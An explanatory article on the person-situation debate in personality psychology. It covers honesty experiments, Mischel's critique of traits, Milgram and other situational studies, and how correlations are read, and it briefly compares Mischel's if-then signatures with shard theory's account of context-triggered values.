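# The person-situation debate, if-then personality signatures and shard theory's context-triggered values

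## What the debate was about and what shard theory claims

The person-situation debate is a long dispute in psychology over how consistently people behave. One side held that people have broad, lasting traits, such as honesty or sociability, that show in most of what they do. The other held that people's behavior varies so much between situations that broad traits explain little of it. The dispute took its modern form in 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel attacked the evidence for traits. According to Furr's encyclopedia entry *Person-Situation Debate*, most theories of personality that came out of the dispute give a role to both the person and the situation.

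Shard theory is a much newer idea, from AI safety research, about what human values are and how people acquire them. It holds that a value is something that influences a person's decisions when particular contexts activate it. Mischel had already arrived at a view that looks similar, in which personality is a stable set of responses to particular situations. Psychologists have argued ever since about how much his view adds to descriptions of personality based on ordinary traits.

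### The dispute over traits

Everyone in the person-situation debate agreed that people act differently in different situations. *People Are Inconsistent*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook by the psychologist David Funder, gives the examples that someone can be shy with strangers but open with family, or conscientious at work but sloppy at home. The debate was over how consistent people are across situations, and whether they are consistent enough to justify describing them by their traits.

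The person-situation debate involved several disagreements. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the two sides disagreed about what mainly causes behaviour, how much one person's acts resemble each other, whether a label such as "extraverted" is useful, whether traits exist, and what psychologists should study. A psychologist could take the situation side on some of these questions and not on others. For instance, one could doubt that traits exist but still believe in personality, understood as the way each person reacts to changing situations. This compromise is called interactionism.

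Situationism is the view that situations explain behaviour better than broad traits do. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from the same textbook, summarises the situationist argument. Personality measurements predict behaviour only up to a low limit, so situations must matter more than traits, which would make personality testing a waste of time and our everyday judgements of character largely wrong. The first conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the behaviour that traits don't explain could come from the situation, but also from chance, poor measurement, or a person's own way of responding to certain situations and not others. Mischel's later work explored that last possibility.

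### Traits, states and situations

A trait is a lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way, by which people differ from one another. Traits are comparative, so to call someone honest is to say that they are more honest than most people. This definition leaves open how widely the tendency shows itself across situations, because that was the question under debate. Some current definitions are less neutral. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes consistency across relevant situations, which would have settled the question by definition in 1968.

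A personality state is how a person is acting, thinking or feeling at one moment, described on the same scale as the trait. In the kind of study Fleeson describes, people carry a small device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable or intellectually engaged they are being then. Those five dimensions, whose names vary, are the "Big Five", the traits with the best claim to being broad. Someone might score 6 for extraversion at a party and 2 in a seminar the next morning. Both scores describe states, and either one alone is weak evidence about the trait.

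Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, pointed out that earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place and activity, such as woodworking, the arithmetic test, the dining hall or the playground. These are nominal situations. A child's habits in woodworking, however stable, are of little help in predicting anything outside woodworking. A psychological situation is defined by the features that matter to the person in it, such as being teased by a peer. Teasing can happen in the dining hall or on the playground, so knowing how a child responds to it helps to predict behaviour in both places.

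Whether a researcher sorts behaviour by place or by provocation affects what they find. Suppose that children tease each other constantly on the playground and hardly ever at meals. A child who lashes out when teased will rank among the most aggressive on the playground and look unremarkable in the dining hall. The child seems inconsistent when behaviour is sorted by place, even though they respond to teasing the same way in both.

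The idea of a psychological situation is still somewhat imprecise. An onlooker can record that someone was teased, but more recent research often relies on people's own perceptions, and two people can perceive the same event quite differently. Bauditz and colleagues describe two commuters in the same traffic jam, one who feels trapped and one who listens to music and stays calm. They distinguish situation contact, which is what a person actually encounters, from situation construal, which is how the person interprets it. A person who is often anxious in situations that he or she rates as threatening may meet more threats than other people, or may see threats where others see none. These are different facts about the person, but a statement of the form "if threatened, then anxious" covers both.

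### Rank order and average level

Most of the evidence in the debate consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely people's standing on one measure matches their standing on another. At +1, someone far above average on the first measure is equally far above average on the second, relative to the spread of scores. At −1, that person is equally far below average on the second. At 0, a straight-line rule can't use standing on the first to help predict standing on the second. Real correlations usually fall well inside these limits. For example, the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature is −0.34 in figures reported in the W. W. Norton textbook, which means that higher stations tend to be colder, with many exceptions.

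Psychologists use the coefficient to measure temporal stability and cross-situational consistency. Temporal stability is how far people keep the same rank order when the same kind of situation recurs, for example whether the students who come late to lectures in October also come late in November. Cross-situational consistency is how far they keep the same rank order from one kind of situation to another, for example whether the students who come late to lectures also leave the shared kitchen dirty. A group can have high temporal stability and very low cross-situational consistency.

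Neither measure reflects how much everyone's behaviour changes together. In an imaginary example, we record the percentage of chances to cheat that each of three schoolchildren takes in three situations: a test with a teacher watching, a test with the teacher out of the room and the answers left on the desk, and a playground contest.

| | Teacher watching | Answers on the desk | Playground contest |
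|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Carla | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Correlation with "teacher watching" | | +1 | −1 |

In the first two columns, average cheating rises from 20 to 70 per cent when the teacher leaves, so the situation matters enormously. Yet Carla is still the most dishonest of the three children and Ann the least, and the correlation between the two columns is exactly 1. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average, which removes the 50 points that the teacher's absence added to every child and leaves −10, 0 and +10 in both columns. We then multiply each child's two figures together and add up the products (100 + 0 + 100 = 200). Dividing by the largest total that columns with this much spread could give, which is also 200, gives 1.

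The playground column shows the opposite. Average cheating is 20 per cent, the same as when the teacher was watching, but the ranking is reversed and the correlation is −1. Someone who looked only at averages would miss this and conclude that the change of situation made no difference.

Whether the situation changes behaviour and whether people keep their places relative to one another are separate questions. A situation can greatly raise or lower a whole group's average while people stay in the same order, so a large experimental effect does not show that traits are absent, and a high correlation does not show that the situation is weak. The W. W. Norton textbook distinguishes absolute from relative consistency: nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the licensing office, but a trait of talkativeness requires only that the talkative remain more talkative than the rest.

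Specialists have described much the same case in opposite terms. Funder writes in the textbook that the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue as well. Fleeson, who puts the usual correlations between single situations at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, concludes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. With a correlation of 0.3, the best guess is that a person will be three tenths as far from average in the second situation as in the first. Suppose a guest is two standard deviations above average at the party (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). If scores follow a bell curve, that guest is more talkative than about 98 people in 100. The best guess for the seminar is 0.6 standard deviations above average, or more talkative than about 73 in 100. The tendency is real, but this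 estimate is far below the most talkative person in the seminar, so Fleeson's wording is safer at correlations of this size.

If the three children in the table met the watched test and the playground contest again a month later and behaved exactly as before, temporal stability would be perfect within each situation, while cross-situational consistency between the two would be as low as it can be. Aggregation, which means averaging a person's behaviour over many occasions or situations to estimate an overall level, would give all three children the same score of 20 per cent. Yet anyone who knew them could say that Ann cheats at games and Carla cheats in class. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, made the same point with two people who are equally aggressive on average, one towards those beneath him and the other towards those with power over him. He argued that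 if those patterns recur, nobody can dismiss them as chance, and they reveal something about what each person wants.

The person and the situation therefore don't compete for a fixed amount of influence. Mischel, the leading critic of traits, and Funder, one of their leading defenders, agree on this. Mischel complained that both sides had missed the point by arguing over which explained more of the variance in behaviour, and Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, called it a mistake to assume that one can matter more only if the other matters less.

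### From honesty tests to shards

The debate goes back to Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who tested schoolchildren's honesty in many situations and published their first results in 1928. They and other researchers checked whether people kept the same rank order across situations and found low correlations. Mischel gathered such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and argued that broad traits predict behaviour too poorly to justify how psychologists were using them. Many colleagues read the book as an attempt to abolish their field, which Mischel later said was a misreading. Defenders of traits replied through the 1970s and 1980s, notably Seymour Epstein, who showed in 1979 that behaviour becomes much more predictable when averaged over many occasions. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that each person also has a stable pattern of the form "if situation A, then behaviour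 X", and offered a model of the mind to explain it. Fleeson wrote in 2004 that both sides had been right, the situationists about single moments and the trait theorists about averages over weeks. Funder wrote in 2009 that the debate had ended as a serious scientific conversation decades before and that traits were "real and important", though his textbook acknowledges that the argument continues at a low level. Shard theory appeared in 2022, in a different field.

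Shard theory was proposed by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They hold that human values are contextual influences on decision-making that grow out of past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of their essay, illustrates this with friendship. A person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, become stronger and more general. This is called a reinforcement event, and the set of context-activated computations that grows from many similar events is a shard. "Value" is thus broader here than in ordinary speech, where it means something a person believes in and would defend. A baby's pull towards a carton of juice and an adult's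 commitment to telling the truth are both values, provided that each steers decisions in the contexts that activate it. The theory's supporters also apply it to AI systems that learn from reward. At the end of 2022 the theory still lacked a precise definition of a shard, and nobody had a procedure for identifying one in a given brain or network.

Mischel and Shoda's model is a precursor of shard theory in the sense that it is an earlier idea of similar form. In both, something lasting inside the person produces different behaviour because different situations activate different parts of it. Showing that the model influenced shard theory would require a citation or some other trace of Mischel's work in the theory's development. CHAI names reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its own input, as shard theory's sources. Two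 groups that start from different places can reach similar ideas because both have noticed something true, or because it is easy to say that almost any behaviour depends on context.

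## Tests of honesty in single situations

The first large body of evidence on whether people behave consistently came from tests that gave children a chance to cheat with no apparent risk, while researchers secretly recorded the results. In *Studies in deceit*, Hartshorne and May (1928) reported results for almost 11,000 schoolchildren aged eight to sixteen. The work was part of the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project they directed at Teachers College, Columbia University. They set tests in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests to find out whether a child who was honest in one setting would be honest in the others.

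### How the deceit tests worked

In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May had already described tests of what children know about good conduct, but a child can know that copying is wrong and still copy. To test conduct, the researchers had to tempt children to be dishonest, let them believe that nobody could check, and then check whether they had been dishonest.

Self-marking is the easiest method to understand. Time's *What Grandma Knew* describes the usual procedure for cheating tests of this type. In a made-up example, a child answers 20 true-or-false questions and gets 12 right. The researchers collect the papers, secretly record every answer, and return the sheets unmarked. They then give the class the correct answers and ask the children to grade their own work. This child hands in a sheet with 17 right answers. The researchers compare it with their record and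 find five changed answers, so the child's cheating score is 5.

The researchers compare each child's answers with the same child's earlier ones, so they don't have to guess how much the child knew. But a child who honestly got 19 right can gain only one mark by cheating, while a child who got 8 right can gain twelve. Children's cheating scores therefore differ partly because some children are better at schoolwork than others.

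Other tests inferred cheating from improbably high scores. In one, children traced a complicated maze with their eyes closed, a task so hard that anyone with a high score had almost certainly peeked. The researchers had to choose a cutoff score for cheating, and a child who peeked only briefly could stay below it. In speed tests, children could add answers after time was up, and the researchers compared their totals with the same children's totals under supervision. To test for stealing, they handed out boxes of puzzles with a coin inside and checked which boxes came back without it. To test for lying, they asked children whether they always did things that adults praise but hardly any child always does.

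Many children cheated when they had the chance. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, where 3 per cent cheated even under close watch and others cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. Dawson (1985), in *The Child Who Cheats*, reports that Hartshorne and May found that only 6 per cent of schoolchildren never cheated. That figure partly depends on how many tests each child took. If every child had a 30 per cent chance of cheating on each of eight separate tests, only about 6 per cent would be honest on all eight (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058).

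### Specific habits or a general factor

These percentages don't reveal whether the same children were cheating each time. For that, Hartshorne and May needed correlations between tests.

Children behaved fairly consistently on nearly identical tests. Copying from an answer key on one school test correlated at about 0.7 with copying from a key on another. Copying correlated at only about 0.3 with adding answers on a speed test, although both took place in the classroom and improved a school mark. The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, so a child who cheated far more than average on one test would be expected to cheat only a little more than average on a different kind.

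Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty, in children of this age, is a set of specific habits rather than a single trait. They thought that a child learns to be honest or dishonest in particular situations, and behaves similarly on two tests to the extent that the situations share elements. The correlation of 0.7 between copying tests shows that children don't behave at random.

Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency in sociable behaviour the following year. As Mischel recounts, Newcomb studied extraversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time a boy talked at table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. The result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave this line of research for social psychology.

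Newcomb's study had only 51 boys, so each correlation is imprecise. If the true value were 0.14 for every pair of situations, the observed values would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and many would be near zero or negative. A correlation of zero between two particular situations is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing in common. The low average is harder to attribute to chance, since 21 situations make 210 possible pairs. The study also complements the honesty tests because it involved no tricks or temptation, so its low correlations can't be a side effect of trying to catch children out. Mischel used both studies in his 1968 critique of traits.

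The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty data in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He set aside the less reliable tests and looked for a general factor among the rest, a single dimension that would explain some of the agreement between all of them. He found one, with the largest component accounting for about 35 to 43 per cent of the variance, depending on the analysis. Burton concluded that children have some general tendency to be honest when tempted, though he agreed with Hartshorne and May that it makes no sense to sort children into the honest and the dishonest.

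The same correlations can support both conclusions. Imagine six tests in which every pair correlates at 0.23. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the six scores that captures as much of their variance as possible, and its share of the total is

(1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6 = 0.36.

That is 36 per cent, which is within Burton's range. Six unrelated tests would give only 17 per cent, so there is a general factor. But if a single factor accounts for all the correlations and affects every test equally, it explains 23 per cent of the variance in each test, leaving 77 per cent for everything else. The 23 per cent is relevant to whether general honesty exists, but the 77 per cent matters more for predicting whether a child will take the coin.

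Statistical checks for a general factor can make it look more important than it is. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Maller (1934) applied one such check, devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman, to correlations between tests of several aspects of character. The check takes four tests at a time. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is multiplied by the correlation between tests 3 and 4, and the product of the correlations between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4 is then subtracted. If one common factor explains all the correlations, the result should be zero, apart from chance. The six imaginary tests pass perfectly, because 0.23 × 0.23 minus 0.23 × 0.23 is zero. They would also pass if every correlation were 0.9, or 0.05. Passing is therefore evidence that one factor is enough to explain the correlations, but it doesn't show how strong that factor is.

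The correlation of 0.7 between copying tests can be used to roughly divide the other 77 per cent. If two copying tests share 70 per cent of their variance, and 23 per cent reflects general honesty, then about 47 per cent is specific to copying. The remaining 30 per cent is chance, plus whatever was peculiar to one test or one day. This calculation applies only to copying and treats the averages as exact. Still, it suggests that Hartshorne and May were right that most of the stable differences between children are specific to the kind of situation, and that Burton was right that they had dismissed the smaller, general part too quickly.

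### Cheating for money

Researchers now mostly test adults and tempt them with money, and in many tasks they never learn which individuals cheated. In a typical task, participants roll a die in private and get paid if they say they rolled the winning number. The experimenter knows how often an honest group would win, so extra wins must come from cheating.

In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies of this type, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. If *p* is the chance of winning honestly and *d* is the proportion of people who would claim a win whatever happens, the proportion who claim a win is *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*. In one study, the honest chance of winning was 25 per cent and 50 per cent of participants claimed a win, which makes *d* one third.

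Of 12 typical participants in that study, eight are honest, and two of those eight win. The other four are prepared to cheat, but one of them wins fairly, so only three lie. Six people collect the money, and the experimenter can't tell which three of them lied.

Heck and colleagues tested whether personality predicts who cheats. Every study they analysed had used a self-report questionnaire to measure honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The trait comes from the HEXACO model, which describes personality with six broad traits instead of the Big Five. After allowing for luck, Heck and colleagues estimated that about 26 per cent of people were prepared to cheat. The estimate was 38.1 per cent for people one standard deviation below the average in honesty-humility and 14.8 per cent for people one standard deviation above it. None of the other HEXACO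 or Big Five traits clearly improved the prediction.

The modesty questions predicted cheating about as well as the fairness questions did, so the questionnaire probably doesn't work only because it asks people whether they are dishonest. Some of its questions do come close to asking that, such as one about willingness to steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. The link between answers and cheating was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, which makes it less likely that participants were acting to match what they had just said about themselves.

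The effect is about as strong as trait researchers would expect. Heck and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.53, so the odds of cheating roughly halve with each standard deviation increase in honesty-humility. If we assume that people cheat when a hidden inclination passes a threshold, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.33 between the trait and the inclination. Its size, after correcting for the luck of the die, is close to the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fleeson gave as the usual upper limit between single situations. A broad trait therefore helps predict a single dishonest act, which is hard to reconcile with the view that honesty is nothing but specific habits. Yet even among people well below average in honesty-humility, an estimated 62 per cent would have reported the die honestly.

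All 16 studies used similar tasks, so they can't show whether people who lie about a die also cheat in other ways. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) went a little further by using two paid measures of dishonesty, with 1,916 people, and confirmed the link with honesty-humility. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several versions of Big Five agreeableness also predicted dishonesty in that study, but none improved the prediction once the researchers accounted for honesty-humility.

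*It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (Markowitz and Levine, 2021) describes an experiment that varied the situation and measured personality. The 114 students had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly ten, and could earn 25 cents for each grid they solved. A randomly chosen group shredded their worksheets before reporting their scores, while the rest handed theirs in. The shredder group claimed to have solved 2.65 grids on average, while the others had actually solved 1.80. Markowitz and Levine took this as evidence that opportunity increases dishonesty, and concluded that personality mattered too.

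The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it first appears. The students who handed in their worksheets also claimed more grids than they had solved, 2.30 on average. The two groups' claims differ by only 0.35 grids, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Markowitz and Levine also analysed data from 5,757 people in many laboratories, which provide better evidence about the effect of the situation. In those data, the chance to cheat raised claims by 0.18 grids, a small but statistically clear increase, and they found no sign that the increase depended on honesty-humility.

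In the small experiment, honesty-humility oddly had its strongest correlation, −0.40, with the number of grids correctly solved by students who handed in their worksheets. The researchers had checked those solutions, so cheating can't explain the correlation. Among students who used the shredder, and so could cheat safely, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps the students high in honesty-humility happened to be slower at puzzles. The experiment is poor evidence that they cheated less, and the reanalysis by Heck and colleagues is a much better guide.

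### Noise and the choice of tests

A single act is a noisy measure of a person because it also depends on luck, mood and whether a neighbour's paper is in view. Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who cheats*, tested adolescents in two waves and found that a surprisingly small share cheated both times. Some of the students who cheated once may have had less reason or a worse opportunity the other time, so this result doesn't show that there are few habitual cheats. An overlap is weak evidence about character until it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If 30 per cent cheated in each wave purely at random, for example, 9 per cent would cheat in both.

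Noise also lowers correlations. Suppose two honesty tests would each correlate at 0.5 with a repeat of themselves, and the tendencies behind them correlate at 0.46. The scores would then correlate at only 0.23, the average that Hartshorne and May found. Honesty could therefore be about twice as consistent as their figure suggests, though the size of the difference depends on how reliable the tests were. Averaging many acts reduces the noise, and this argument became the main reply to Mischel.

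Correlations can be low even without noise if one test tempts almost everybody and another tempts almost nobody. Suppose that 3 per cent of pupils cheat under close watch, as in Manhattan, that half cheat when the teacher leaves, and that everyone who cheats under watch also cheats when the teacher is away. These pupils are as consistent as they could be, since the boldest cheat in both situations, the next boldest only when the teacher is away, and the rest in neither. Yet if the researcher records only whether each pupil cheated, the correlation between the two situations is 0.18, the highest possible with these rates of cheating.

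The experimenter's choice of tests also affects the average correlation. Suppose that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.3, roughly as copying and speed tests did. A researcher who gives four copying tests will report an average of 0.7. One who gives four tests, each of a different kind, will report 0.3, and one who gives two tests of each of two kinds will report 0.43. The same children could produce all three averages, so there is no single figure for how consistent honesty is until someone decides which situations to sample.

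That decision depends partly on what counts as honesty. *Honest Behavior* (Cooper, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) counts dodging questions, leaving things out and making true but misleading statements as departures from honesty, although none of these is strictly a lie. Someone might do all three at work every day and still report a die roll truthfully, and a researcher who had only the die roll would call this person honest.

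Behaviour also depends on what the situation means to the person in it. Mischel argued that there is no reason to expect someone to behave similarly in two situations unless they mean the same thing to that person. Hartshorne and May classed copying an answer and keeping a coin as deceit, and by an adult's standards both are. But a child who copies because a bad mark means trouble at home may have no interest in the coin, and would look inconsistent for the same reason as the child who lashes out only when teased.

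## Mischel's 1968 critique and experiments that change the situation

In his 1968 book, Mischel reviewed existing research, and his main claim was that results like Hartshorne and May's were normal in psychology. Meanwhile, social psychologists were running experiments in which a small change of circumstances altered what most people did. Writers often cite the two kinds of evidence together, but correlations measure whether people keep their rank order across situations, while most of the experiments measure only how far a group's average moves.

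### The arguments of *Personality and Assessment*

In the opening chapter of *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel distinguished several meanings of the word "trait". Some psychologists used it only to summarise observed differences between people, others used it as a convenient explanation, and many believed that traits exist inside people and cause their behaviour. It is easy to mistake the summary for a cause. If we call a boy aggressive because he hits other children, we can't then explain the hitting by his aggressiveness without other evidence of it. Mischel judged such concepts by whether they help to analyse, predict or change behaviour, and he thought that broad traits did badly.

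Mischel's best-known argument was that personality questionnaires had limited predictive power. Their scores usually correlated between 0.20 and 0.30 with something researchers had measured in another way. Mischel called this correlation the "personality coefficient", in a passage that Funder quotes. He accepted that two questionnaires often correlate much more strongly with each other. But the same person fills in both, and someone who thinks of himself as sociable will say so on each. In 1980 the psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the limit to 0.40, so both 0.30 and 0.40 appear in later writing.

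Mischel also argued that behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another, relying on the low correlations that Hartshorne and May, Newcomb and others had found. This would help to explain the limit on prediction, since a single score reveals little about behaviour that varies so much between situations.

Mischel also tried to explain why almost everyone believes in traits if people are this inconsistent. He argued that the traits we perceive come partly from the observer. We have ideas about which qualities go together, so after seeing a colleague arrive on time we may assume that she is also tidy and careful with money. We also see most people in only a few settings. This explains how people could believe in traits more strongly than the evidence warrants, but it doesn't show that any particular judgement is wrong. If our judgement of the colleague predicts what she does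 when we aren't there, it must be partly about her.

Some behaviour lasts for years, and Mischel thought that stable situations partly explained this. His book describes a boy whose mother brings him to a clinic because he is demanding, unruly and stubborn. A trait theorist would look for a lasting quality in the boy, while a behaviourist would look for what currently keeps the behaviour going. If shouting makes his mother give in, he will probably keep shouting for as long as it works, and a researcher who measured him once a year would report a stable trait. The problem with this argument is that people help to create their own situations. Sociable people go to more parties, and a demanding child may wear down any parent. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to situations at random.

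Funder's textbook summarizes Mischel's view of how important personality is as "not much". Mischel had objected to such readings as early as 1973. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), he complained that readers wrongly took him to be denying any consistency in people, dismissing the differences between them and attributing most of their behavior to situations. Three decades later, Mischel wrote that a student had told him about a licensing examination that asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, with Mischel as the correct answer. He wrote that the examiners could keep the question if "personality" meant broad adjectives that ignore the situation. He still thought such adjectives were too crude to capture how finely people distinguish between situations. He said the main message of his 1968 book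 was that psychologists had to include the situation in how they define and measure personality.

### What a correlation of 0.30 means

Critics of traits often square the correlation. A trait that correlates with behaviour at 0.30 then explains 9 per cent of the variance, which sounds negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, describe squaring as a common way of misreading such results. In 1982, Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed counting successful and failed predictions instead.

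Imagine 200 people on a long train journey. Half of them have high scores on a sociability questionnaire, and half of the 200 will start a conversation with a stranger. We predict that the high scorers will talk and the low scorers won't. With a correlation of 0.30, the result is:

| | Starts a conversation | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers | 65 (prediction right) | 35 (prediction wrong) |
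| 100 low scorers | 35 (prediction wrong) | 65 (prediction right) |

With a correlation of 0.30, each row has 50 plus half of 100 × 0.30, or 65, correct predictions. Across the two rows, we make 130 correct predictions and 70 mistakes, whereas tossing a coin would give about 100 of each. With a correlation of 0.40, we would make 140 correct predictions, or 70 per cent, and W. W. Norton's textbook uses this figure to argue that 0.40 is not a small correlation.

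The table is slightly generous to traits. It treats 0.30 as the correlation between two yes-or-no measures, but most personality scores, and many measures of behaviour, are matters of degree. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30, and we split both at the middle, the proportion of correct predictions is

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60.

That is about 119 correct predictions in 200. An employer who hires hundreds of people can profit from an advantage of this size, but it helps little in predicting what one acquaintance will do next Tuesday.

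We should also expect a low limit if behaviour has many causes. Suppose ten independent influences, one of them a trait, contribute equally to how much a person talks at a party. Each then explains a tenth of the variance and correlates with talking at √0.1, or about 0.32. The trait would matter as much as any other influence, but its correlation would barely exceed Mischel's limit. Funder argues more generally that when behaviour has several causes, correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 may be near the maximum for any one of them.

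### Obedience, hurry and a found coin

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the early 1960s are the most famous evidence for the power of the situation. A participant acted as a teacher and gave a memory test to a learner in another room. For each wrong answer, the experimenter told the teacher to give a stronger electric shock, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. In the version that philosophers usually discuss, he demanded to be let out, and by 270 volts he was screaming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 80 per cent of participants went at least that far, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. Shard theory's supporters also try to explain this result.

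W. W. Norton's *The Power of the Situation*, a chapter from a social psychology textbook, mentions several features that made it hard for participants to stop. They couldn't have guessed at the start what the experiment would involve, and the experimenter said he took responsibility. The shocks also increased in small steps, which left no obvious point at which to refuse, since someone who has just given 225 volts has little new reason to object to 255.

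Milgram changed these conditions one at a time, with new participants in each version. Forty per cent of participants went to the end when the learner sat in the same room, 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate, and about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later. These differences make it hard to argue that the participants simply enjoyed hurting people. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated the procedure but ended it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of 40.

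John Darley and Daniel Batson studied a much milder pressure in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. They told some students they were late, some that they were just on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those on time and 10 per cent of those running late.

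There were only 40 students, so these percentages represent five out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten. Darley and Batson also measured the students' religious outlook with questionnaires, but the scores didn't predict who would stop. This seems to favour the situation over personality, although a study of 40 people would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about half of the time. The topic of the talk may have mattered too. Of the students who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample this small.

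The most extreme result came from Alice Isen and Paula Levin in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and an assistant dropped a folder of papers near each person leaving the booth. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 (88 per cent) helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't (4 per cent). These figures give a correlation of about 0.85, which is suspiciously high for such a trivial cause.

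Other researchers had trouble repeating the dime study's result. Blevins and Murphy in 1974, and Weyant and Clark in 1977, found no clear effect, although Levin and Isen reported in 1975 that people who found a dime were more likely to post a letter left in the booth. The broader idea that good moods make people helpful has held up better. The W. W. Norton textbook cites a large review that found a correlation of 0.26 between good mood and helping. In a table like the one for the train passengers, that means 63 in every 100 people in a good mood would help, and 37 in every 100 of the rest, compared with 88 and 4 in the original dime study.

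### Funder and Ozer's reply

Situationists had compared two different kinds of number. They described traits by correlations, which looked small, and experiments by percentages or statistical significance, which looked impressive. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer went back to some of the classic experiments and converted their results into correlations too. W. W. Norton's textbook reports these:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
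|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling a lie | Attitude change | −0.36 |
| Hurry | Helping | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | 0.36 |

The first row comes from a study by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, who paid students to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Students who were paid less came to like the task more. The other rows include the seminarian and Milgram experiments. All five correlations are about as large as the "personality coefficient" that critics cited as evidence that traits are weak. They are larger than most effects of situations because Funder and Ozer chose famous studies. A later review of social psychology put the average effect of a situation at 0.21, with about two thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36.

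This reply refutes the argument that traits must be unimportant because they correlate with behaviour at only 0.30 or 0.40, since the same argument would dismiss Milgram's findings. Traits still predict single acts no better than before, though, and roughly equal correlations don't mean that persons and situations matter equally. The experimenter decides how strong to make the pressure, and a more urgent appointment might have produced a stronger correlation than −0.39. Each experiment also varies only one of a situation's many features.

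The comparison can look different when researchers consider several features of a situation at once. Alfano's *A plague on both your houses* cites research on eight such features, including whether there is a duty to perform or a chance to deceive someone. Together they accounted for 24 to 74 per cent of the variance in behaviour, compared with 3 to 18 per cent for the five main traits. Figures like these can't establish how important situations are in general, because they depend on which situations and people the researchers include.

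### Situationism in moral philosophy

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the experiments to argue against virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality. Harman wrote in 1999 that there is no evidence that people have the kind of character traits that ordinary moral thought requires. According to the article's abstract on PhilArchive, believing in such traits leads to much evil, and we should teach ourselves to stop. Doris argued in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) that people typically lack character.

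Doris attacked what he called global traits. Someone with global compassion would act compassionately again and again in similar situations, and also across very different ones, including those that make compassion difficult. Harman and Doris reasoned that if most people had this virtue, most would behave compassionately in well-designed experiments. The experiments suggested that helping depends on things like finding a coin or being late for an appointment, and that screams from the next room may not stop someone from giving shocks. Harman and Doris concluded that most people don't have the traditional virtues or vices, though Doris allowed that a few might.

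This standard is much stricter than the comparative standard psychologists use. Everyone in a group could fail Doris's test by helping less when in a hurry, yet still rank in the same order of helpfulness. The experiments could therefore refute the claim that global virtues are widespread without refuting the existence of the traits personality psychologists study.

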